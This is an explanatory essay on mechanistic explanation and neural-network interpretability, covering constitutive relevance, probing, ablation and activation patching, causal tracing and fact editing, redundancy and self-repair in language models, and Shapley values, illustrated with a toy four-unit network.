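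Someone who only wants to know which parts to mention may not care much about losing a special non-causal relation, but the lack of a criterion for non-components does matter. Leaving a part out of an explanation implies that it is irrelevant, and an experiment that finds no effect doesn't establish this if another part could have compensated. Couch's earlier *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* separates relevant from irrelevant parts differently, in a way that Baumgartner and Gebharter associate with minimal sufficiency and necessity. One kidney is enough, and nothing is enough without a kidney, so such an account could include both kidneys even though neither is indispensable. This approach resembles Strevens's removal procedure.

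### A model or a sketch?

Once we know which parts are relevant, we still have to decide how much to say about them. A drug trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how, so a mechanistic explanation needs more than an input and an output. Craver has asked for much more, and his best-known example is the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a neuron.

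Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the model in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. It treats the current through the neuron's membrane as a sum of separate currents, mainly of sodium and potassium ions. The potassium current is

I = g · n⁴ · (V − E)

where V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which the potassium current would be zero, and g is the greatest possible conductance. The quantity n lies between 0 and 1 and changes with the voltage at rates that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements. The fourth power makes sense if potassium can pass only when four independent gates are open, each with probability n. With similar terms for the other currents, the equations reproduce the shape of the pulse.

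The model included the opening and closing of membrane channels but did not specify the molecular mechanism behind it. Craver concluded that the model was a "mechanism sketch" rather than a fully satisfactory explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the view that more relevant detail makes an explanation better. It lists several philosophers who reject that view because leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm.

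Siegel and Craver point out that a law can explain one fact but only restate another. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature helps to explain the pop. If she asks why gases expand when heated, the same law only restates the fact in mathematical form. We can extend this distinction to the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which explain how the separate currents add up to a pulse of a certain shape. Any channel with the same conductance at each moment would contribute the same current, so its molecular structure adds nothing to that explanation. But if we ask why the conductance changes with voltage as it does, the fitted rates mainly describe what we want to explain. It is therefore fair to call the model a sketch of why conductance depends on voltage, but that label seems too harsh for its explanation of the pulse.

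### Abstraction and minimal models

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defend abstraction from within the mechanistic tradition. They argue that an explanation of how a mechanism's organisation produces its behaviour can succeed by leaving out the specifics of the parts. For example, suppose gene A switches on gene B, and gene C switches on only when the products of both are present. If A is active only briefly, B's product doesn't build up in time and C stays off. The arrangement filters out short signals, and this explanation works for many different genes. Naming the proteins would make it longer without making it clearer why short signals have no effect.

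Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), arguing that a minimal model can help explain systems even though it omits or distorts nearly everything about them. The standard example is universality, the similar behaviour of fluids and magnets near their critical points. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the density difference between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to a power of the remaining temperature gap. The exponent is about 0.33 for many fluids, and certain magnets lose their magnetisation with the same exponent. So does the Ising model, although it is only a three-dimensional grid of arrows that point up or down, each influenced by its neighbours.

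Physicists explain the agreement by averaging over small blocks of a system, describing the result in the same terms, and repeating the procedure. Most microscopic differences shrink at each step. The features that survive include the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the interactions, and these fix the exponent. Batterman and Rice conclude that the model is explanatory because this procedure shows that the differences are irrelevant, not because the model shares features with real fluids.

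Universality refutes the view that every extra detail improves an explanation, because the shape of a water molecule does not help to explain an exponent that water shares with carbon dioxide. It is less of a problem for mechanists who ask only for relevant details, since the averaging argument shows that the shape is irrelevant. But there is still disagreement about what makes a model explanatory. Siegel and Craver say that a constitutive explanation must reveal some, though not all, of the details of the underlying mechanism. A grid of arrows does not depict a fluid's molecules, so mechanists have to say either that it captures something about how the molecules are organised or that the explanation is of another kind.

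### Relevant to which contrast?

Craver denies ever thinking that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. But if convenience is the only reason for omitting a detail, the explanation would still be better with it, which is what his critics dispute.

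Craver and David Kaplan gave a fuller answer in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). Kohár and Krickel's *Compare and Contrast* (2020) summarises it as the claim that only details relevant to the phenomenon improve an explanation, where the phenomenon is a contrast, such as one axon producing longer pulses than another. If a drug has blocked potassium channels in the first axon, those channels are relevant, but sodium channels that are the same in both axons are not, even though neither axon could produce a normal pulse without them.

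Kohár and Krickel argue that the proposal needs modifying, and that even the modified version leaves it unclear how to determine which parts are relevant to a contrast. The axons suggest why, since sodium channels lie between the stimulus and the pulse in both of them and so could pass all the matched experiments. Those experiments show that a part contributes to a behaviour, but mechanists need a further criterion to show that it accounts for the difference between two behaviours.

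Kohár and Krickel also raise the "Vertical More Details are Better" objection. Even if irrelevant parts are left out, each relevant part has parts of its own. The channel matters to the pulse, the protein's structure matters to the channel, and the charges on its atoms matter to the structure. If all of these are relevant, an explanation that includes every relevant detail seems to have to go down to fundamental physics. Specifying a contrast sometimes limits the detail needed. For the drugged axon, it may be enough to say that the channels are blocked, whereas the contrast between a normal channel and a mutant one may depend on a single amino acid. But to stop at the blocked channels, we have to assume that knowing how the drug blocks them would not improve the explanation of the longer pulse. Kohár and Krickel offer answers to both challenges.

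The two sides now agree that a complete explanation need not contain every detail of a mechanism. Both can leave the shape of the water molecule out of an explanation of the critical exponent, because physicists have shown independently that it makes no difference. For most mechanisms, nobody has shown which details make no difference. Siegel and Craver still list as open problems which theory of constitutive relevance is right and at which level an explanation should stop. They also leave open whether ideas such as proportionality and specificity, which were developed for causes and effects, can be adapted to wholes and parts.

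## How is a single component tested for its effect?

It is hard to show which details of a worm or a kidney make no difference, partly because the experiments are difficult to run. Such experiments are easy to run in a neural network, but their results depend on choices such as which replacement value to put in and how to measure the output.

### Reading information from an activation

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly relied on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. According to Mueller and colleagues, probing spread in the late 2010s, when large language models began to outperform older systems and nobody knew why. But probing studies lacked consistent baselines and rarely tested their claims causally, which probably encouraged the move to interventions.

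In the four-unit network, a probe that predicts yes whenever h4 is above 0.5 is right on all four inputs, and so is the same probe on h1 or h2. Its accuracy therefore can't distinguish h1 and h2, which produce the decision, from h4, which isn't connected to the output. More data or a better classifier wouldn't reveal the difference, but changing h4 would, because the score would stay the same.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. They add that probes can pick up accidental correlations. A successful probe still helps researchers choose where to intervene. Hu and colleagues recommend then removing or changing the information the probe found and checking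 whether later computations change as expected.

### Ablation and the indirect effect

The simplest intervention is ablation. Early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance usually declined gradually rather than collapsing. To test a particular component, an analyst does the following:

1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Run it again on the same input, but replace the component's activation with another value and let the later layers compute as usual.
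3. Subtract the first output from the second, and average over many inputs if the question is about behaviour in general.

On the input (1,1), the four-unit network has a score of 2.1 and outputs yes. Replacing one unit at a time with zero gives these results:

| Unit set to 0 | New score | Change in score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.1 | −1 | yes |
| h2 | 1.1 | −1 | yes |
| h3 | 2 | −0.1 | yes |
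| h4 | 2.1 | 0 | yes |

Ranking the units by change in score gives the order we would expect from the formula. The decision never changes, so an analyst who recorded only decisions would find no difference between h1, which supplies nearly half of the score, and h4, which supplies none.

In activation patching, the replacement value comes from running the network on a contrasting input. The effect of the replacement is

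S = Y(x, M(x_corr)) − Y(x, M(x))

Here x is the original input, often called the clean input, and x_corr is the contrasting or corrupted one. M is the component, so M(x) is its activation on x and M(x_corr) is its activation on x_corr. Y(x, m) is the chosen measure of the output when the network runs on x with the component set to m. The second term, Y(x, M(x)), is therefore just the ordinary output on x. A negative S means that the replacement lowers the output. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their sign is reversed.)

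S is called an indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose x is (1,1) and x_corr is (0,1). Changing the whole input lowers the score from 2.1 to 0.1, a total effect of −2. The indirect effect is −1 through each of h1 and h2. It is 0 through h3, which has the same value on both inputs, and 0 through h4, which changes but has no influence. These add up to the total only because the score is a plain sum of the units. Changing the whole input also turns the decision from yes to no, but none of the four indirect effects is large enough to do that alone.

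### What to put in the component's place

To find out what a component contributes, an analyst has to replace its activation with something else, and no replacement is neutral. Zero is easy to use, but a unit may rarely or never be zero normally. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. The table shows the effect of each replacement on h1, whose average over the four inputs is 0.5.

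| Input | Original | h1 = 0 | h1 = 0.5 (mean) | h1 resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, no | 0, no | 0.5, no | 0 or 1, no or yes |
| (0,1) | 0.1, no | 0.1, no | 0.6, yes | 0.1 or 1.1, no or yes |
| (1,0) | 2, yes | 1, yes | 1.5, yes | 1 or 2, yes |
| (1,1) | 2.1, yes | 1.1, yes | 1.6, yes | 1.1 or 2.1, yes |

On (0,1), setting h1 to zero changes nothing because it was already zero. Setting it to its average, 0.5, raises the score to 0.6 and changes the decision to yes. This happens because 0.5, a value h1 never takes, happens to push the score over the threshold, so the change doesn't show that the network needs h1 to output no on this input.

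Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later parts of the network would have used. Spoofing adds false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The wrong yes on (0,1) is a case of spoofing. So is the yes that can result when resampling sets h1 to 1 while h2 is 0, since the two are always equal in the intact network.

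To measure deletion alone, Li and Janson ask how well the network could perform at best if the component carried no information about the current input. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant a* that minimises the average loss, which measures how far the altered network's outputs are from the original ones. Replacing the component with zero, its mean or a random resample also removes all information about the current input. None of these can give a lower average loss than a*, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

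The best constant depends on how we measure the loss. If the loss is the squared error in the score, the best constant for h1 is its mean, 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.25. Zero and resampling both give an average loss of 0.5. If the loss counts wrong decisions, any constant above −0.5 and up to 0.4 gives no errors, so zero is an optimal replacement but the mean is not.

Li and Janson found large differences between ablation methods when they tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampling and 11.1 per cent of the loss from zeroing.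 They attribute most of the loss measured by the usual methods to spoofing.

They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a similar sentence with different names. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to the counterfactual ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This is encouraging but isn't an independent check, because counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth. Its replacement value depends on the original sentence, so it may leave some useful information in place.

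Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. Its constant is found by training, so it is an estimate. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. Optimal ablation also measures only the damage that remains under the most favourable constant. That suits the question Li and Janson ask, but an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a unit failed and output zero should set that output to zero.

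### Which run to change, and how to corrupt the input

An analyst can patch in either direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, or a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. Take (1,1) as clean and (0,1) as corrupted. Putting the corrupted value of h1 into the clean run leaves the decision at yes, because h2 is still 1. Putting the clean value of h1 into the corrupted run raises the score from 0.1 to 1.1 and changes the decision from no to yes. The results do not conflict, because the first shows that the yes decision does not need h1 and the second shows that h1 can produce it by itself.

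*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studies patching from the clean run into the corrupted one and leaves a comparison with the reverse direction to future work. Its standard example has three runs. The first uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The second uses the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The third uses the corrupted prompt again, with one activation restored from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", the restored component appears to matter.

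Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum produces another ordinary sentence. Researchers can instead add random noise to the numbers that encode "Eiffel Tower", so they don't have to find a matching sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. When they used noise, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, but when they swapped names, that peak was barely noticeable. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored together.

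They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation, which is close to what Li and Janson call spoofing. Part of the evidence comes from a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in sentences about John and Mary. On clean sentences, these heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names keeps this pattern but exchanges the names' roles. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them then recovers only about half of the model's preference for the right name, compared with all of it when the names are swapped.

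Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend swapping where a suitable pair of prompts exists. The choice of word to swap also matters. They missed most of the three heads that copy names when they changed the second "John" in the sentence, but almost every method found all three when they changed the first mention of each name.

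### How to measure the output

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Analysts can measure the effect of patching by the change in the probability of the right answer, or by the change in the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, mainly because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that do this in the task with John and Mary. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by swapping names, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. Restoring a head couldn't lower it by more than 0.03, because a probability can't be negative. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least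 0.027. Restoring one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and they detected both heads with it.

The logit difference also excludes heads that aren't specific to the task. A head that raised the logits of all names equally would make "Mary" more probable without helping the model choose between Mary and John. Whether to exclude such a head depends on what the analyst wants to explain. If they want to explain why the model answered with a name at all, the head may be the cause they need to find.

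Averaging over inputs can hide effects too. Replacing h1 with its mean changes the score by +0.5 on two inputs and by −0.5 on the other two, so the average change is zero. Squaring the changes before averaging avoids this cancellation but loses their direction.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Even a perfectly executed ablation may teach us little about how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check what each method revealed. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, in which they could cleanly remove any one. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and tested whether each still started after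 a removal.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games. Some of these removals stopped only a single game, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to describe such a transistor as, for example, a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors carry out simple operations that any program might use, such as adding binary digits, and testing different games would probably have produced a different set of apparent specialists.

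The ablations did identify causes, since *Donkey Kong* fails to start without certain transistors. But whether a game starts is a very coarse measure of what a chip does, and many different faults would lead to the same failure. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers often try something similar by choosing narrow tasks, such as completing the sentences about John and Mary.

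Later work disagrees about what was missing. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that it was a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles, rather than data. Hu and colleagues similarly advise neural network researchers to state which operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. For a transistor in an adder, that would mean predicting which sums come out wrong. They illustrate the need for this with the zebra finch. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden failure partly reflects the shock to other regions, so it doesn't show what the silenced region does.

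In response to the microprocessor study, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, questioned the practice of removing one part at a time. They evolved a small network to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical human. Removing one of its neurons, neuron 0, had little effect on the score. Yet cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself lowered the score more than any other single removal. The network couldn't relearn, so the difference must come from what the rest of neuron 0 does without that connection. When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed parts in many combinations, neuron 0 ranked as the most important neuron.

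This improves the ranking of parts, but a ranking alone wouldn't have revealed the adders in the microprocessor. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine their network's internal workings separately to find out what its important parts did. They traced the most critical contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Some researchers hope to use single-component tests to correct what a model has learned. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores activations from the clean run. They found the largest average effects in early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. They then designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such MLP so that the model outputs a different claim, for example that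 the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing identifies the best place to edit an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large.

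Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default layer, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. One weakness of this first test is that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict.

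That objection is weaker against further experiments by Hase and colleagues, who tried four editing methods and several other tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. The choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They tested only two models, on short factual sentences in English.

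In their interpretation, tracing shows where information about a fact travels in the existing network, whereas editing shows where a change could alter the answer. An edit can work even at a unit that played no part in the original decision. In the four-unit network, for example, patching h4 never has any effect because its outgoing weight is zero. But if we change that weight to −3, both inputs that used to produce a yes now produce a no, and the other two scores stay exactly as they were.

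Tracing may still point to roughly the right region on average. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied it to two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens and to two matched models that write from left to right. In all four, tracing identified the same early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. In the two masked models, the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with this region, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring editing success directly. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts.

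The location traced for an individual fact may even change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool that traced "Paris" to layer 16 when the prompt said that the Eiffel Tower is in the middle of a city. The tool traced the same answer to layer 12 when the prompt began "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they cast doubt on the idea that a fact is located in a single layer.

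Researchers also use edits as evidence that they have located a behaviour correctly. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with a model of seven billion weights and questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch used probes to select the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of edit to 16 random heads worked much less well, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads were special.

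The advantage of heads selected by probe accuracy over random heads largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set. The best edit to the selected heads worked about as well as retraining across the whole model, but the best edit to random heads often did too. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that were each just as effective alone, though none had a high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model wrote its own answers. They had done better in the first comparison partly because the simple edit used the same activation statistics as the probes. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a behaviour is located unless equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail.

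## What if several components can do the same job?

On the input (1,1), the four-unit network still outputs yes if you remove any one unit, so testing units one at a time suggests that none of them matters to the decision. But setting both h1 and h2 to zero lowers the score to 0.1 and changes the decision to no.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. In preemption, only one cause produces the effect, but a backup would produce it if the first failed. The network becomes an example of preemption if we rewire h2 to be 1 only when x1 is 1 and h1 is 0. On (1,1), h1 is then 1, h2 is 0 and the score is 1.1. If we set h1 to zero, h2 switches on and the score is still 1.1. We therefore can't detect h1's contribution even from the score, although h1 supplied almost all of the original 1.1.

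### Which redundant part is the cause?

John Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. He thought that an event with a reliable backup was not a cause, but Strevens argues in *Mackie Remixed* that Mackie's own definition gives a better answer. To count as a cause, a factor needs only one list of true conditions that entails the outcome when the factor is included but not when it is removed, and that list need not mention any backup. In the original network, h1 and h2 both pass, as they did under the kairetic account. In the rewired network, h1 still passes, but h2 fails because "h2 = 1" is false.

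Strevens still has to revise the definition because it counts too many things as causes. Over the four inputs, the decision is yes whenever h4 is 1. That generalisation and "h4 = 1" together entail a yes, so the definition would count h4 as a cause. Strevens therefore requires each step of the derivation to follow a real causal link. He also excludes lists that could come true without describing what produced the outcome. For example, in the rewired network, "x1 is 1, and h2 switches on if h1 fails" entails a yes, but h2 never switched on.

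Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes through interventions, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts Halpern's modified version of their definition. A set of factors is an actual cause if changing them while holding some others at their actual values would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller set would do. In the rewired network, setting h1 to 0 while holding h2 at its actual value of 0 changes the decision to no, so h1 is the cause. In the original network, setting h1 to 0 while holding h2 at its actual value of 1 leaves the decision at yes, so only h1 and h2 together qualify.

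Earlier versions of the definition let the analyst hold other factors at values they didn't have. If we hold h2 at 0, changing h1 does change the decision, so each unit counts as a cause by itself. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) likewise counts each arsonist as a cause when they all drop matches and one match would have started the fire. The definitions differ on whether h1 is a cause or only part of one, but none implies that both units were irrelevant.

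### Backups in language models

Researchers first noticed backups in GPT-2 small, in the task with John and Mary. When they ablated the name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, later heads copied it instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures one of these backups, head 6 in layer 10. In the intact model, this head puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names. When the main name movers are ablated, it adds 0.21, while a random comparison head stays near zero. This resembles preemption, although the backup contributes a little even in the intact model.

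McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a different model, a member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family with seven billion weights. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated each layer's attention or MLP block in turn, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. They also measured each block's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred token with everything else held fixed. Ablating a block usually lowered that logit by less than the direct effect, because later layers changed in response and made up for part of the loss. For blocks in the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

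McGrath and colleagues observed this compensation in a model trained without dropout. Some researchers had suspected that dropout was responsible, since disabling random units during training could encourage a network to develop spares. A spare attention layer explained only part of the compensation. Late MLPs normally push down the logit of the preferred token, and they pushed it down less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLPs.

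Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the rewired four-unit network, ablating h1 removes a direct effect of 1 and leaves the score unchanged, so self-repair is 1, which is complete.

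Repair in real models was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the output. A head's contribution often points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shrinks the stream. The network then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the other components' contributions to the right answer. They roughly estimate that this compensates for 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Some of the repair also came from a few neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's contribution and did so less after the head was removed.

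Neither of these mechanisms involves a spare component taking over a job. Rescaling may be a side effect of ablation, but later layers also cancel earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). They found no such pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first saw backup heads, so cancellation between adjacent layers can't fully explain self-repair.

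Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for circuits that represent whether something is alive. In each of four models, the researchers removed a circuit that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the behaviour by the paper's measure, then ran the same search on what was left. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The search could have missed a larger or more scattered backup.

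Partial repair harms an explanation less than complete repair would. Rushing and Nanda point out that an analyst looking for a circuit only has to decide which components matter, and the most important ones usually stand out even if ablation understates their effects. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified. McGrath and colleagues raise the harder question of whether the original layer or the layers that compensate for it are responsible for the output. They suggest that actual causation might help. In the rewired network, Halpern's modified definition identifies h1 as a cause, since h1 produced the output on that input.

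### Missed causes and broken chains

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that redundancy predictably biases interpretability research. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing either has little effect, and a search over single neurons misses both. In preemption, the search finds the active cause but misses the backup, which takes effect only when the active cause is removed. Mueller adds that networks may encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, so a search that accepts a few missed components in exchange for speed could consistently overlook those kinds.

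Mueller's other concern is that one thing can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards her and survives because she ducks, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, in the rewired network, changing h1 changes h2, and changing h2 while h1 stays fixed changes the score, but changing h1 and letting h2 respond leaves the score at 1.1. He expects this to be common in networks, except where everything from one component has to pass through the next.

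An analyst therefore has to choose between two incomplete pictures. Earlier researchers had found a feature in a small model, Pythia-70M, that helps the model continue numbered lists. Their circuit showed nothing feeding into this feature, because they had kept only components with a measurable effect on the final output. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own activation. He found upstream features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. This explains how the model builds the feature, but the new circuit also included features for citations, which may have reflected the sample of text more than the behaviour.

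Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though backups were well documented. He thought the effects of components with the same job would usually add up, so removing any one of them would have some measurable effect. Continuous measures therefore help, but analysts often apply a cut-off at the end, which can still exclude components with small individual effects.

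### Testing whether a component is enough

One remedy is to test sufficiency as well as necessity. If we set all four units to zero, restoring h1 or h2 alone gives a yes, but restoring h3 or h4 alone does not. Testing both ways takes about twice as many runs as ablation alone.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two tests to classify connections in GPT-2 small. In an AND relation, a component needs all of its inputs, so corrupting any one of them disrupts it. In an OR relation, any one input is enough, so restoring one in a corrupted run reveals its effect. Both tests detect inputs whose effects add up. To check the classification, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, removing a single OR connection did little damage, and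 removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

In the task with John and Mary, OR relations almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND relations usually joined heads with different functions. This is good evidence of interchangeable parts, though the additive connections contributed much more to the output, as Mueller's caution would suggest. However, the method compares a circuit found by corrupting activations with one found by restoring them, and if one is much larger than the other, it may misclassify additive connections as AND or OR. Adding the missing OR connections also didn't make the circuits noticeably more faithful.

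The label for how components combine also depends on what we are explaining. Units h1 and h2 are additive if we are explaining the score, but they have an OR relation if we are explaining the decision.

Both tests miss some redundancy. Suppose three units each add 1 to a score, and the network answers yes when the score is above 1.5. Removing one unit leaves a score of 2, so the answer is still yes. Restoring one unit after removing all three gives a score of 1, so the answer is still no. Each unit looks irrelevant, although together they determine the answer.

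Testing whole sets for sufficiency is harder still. *FlyHack* (2026) examines ten models of the fly's visual system to find which of their 604 connections are enough to detect the direction of motion. The researchers ranked the connections by their individual effects, kept the highest-ranked and set the rest to zero. They typically had to keep 320 for the model to pass six of eight test clips. When they instead replaced the other connections with averages for the same clip, a search usually found sets of only about five connections that passed. But few of those sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The averages contained information about the clip, so those few connections were not enough by themselves.

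### Removing components together

Joint ablation tests redundancy directly by removing several components at once. Testing every combination takes 15 runs for the four-unit network, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have more than 10⁴³ combinations, including 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Analysts can save effort by removing the components they have already found and retesting the rest. As Mueller notes, this works for backups because the active component gives analysts a place to start. It doesn't help with overdetermination, where removing any single component has no effect.

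If two components back each other up, removing both does more damage than the two separate removals combined. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite for 20 pairs of features in a model of single-cell biology. Removing both features had less effect than the two separate removals combined. The paper interprets this as redundancy, and the features' effects do overlap. But two steps of a single process would also give this result, because breaking either one stops the process.

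Removing more components can bring back the original prediction, because each removal changes what the remaining components compute. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for the smallest number of top-ranked components whose removal changes a prediction. The quick method repeatedly halves the range of possible numbers, which is reliable only if a changed prediction stays changed as more components are removed. It found the true minimum for 84 to 100 per cent of predictions, but in one case it overshot by 25 components.

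### Averaging over every combination

Shapley values come from Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. They give each component its average marginal contribution over all coalitions, meaning all the sets of other components it could join. For n components, the value for component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the outcome when we ablate everything outside S. Equivalently, we can add the components in every possible order and average how much the outcome changes when we add i.

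For the decision on (1,1), let v(S) be 1 if the network outputs yes with the units outside S set to zero, and 0 otherwise. Adding h1 to S turns a no into a yes only if S does not contain h2. The sets that qualify are the empty set, with a weight of 1/4, and {h3}, {h4} and {h3, h4}, with a weight of 1/12 each, so h1 gets a value of 0.5. By symmetry, h2 also gets 0.5, while h3 and h4 get 0 because they never change the decision. The values sum to 1, so they divide the whole change from no to yes among the units.

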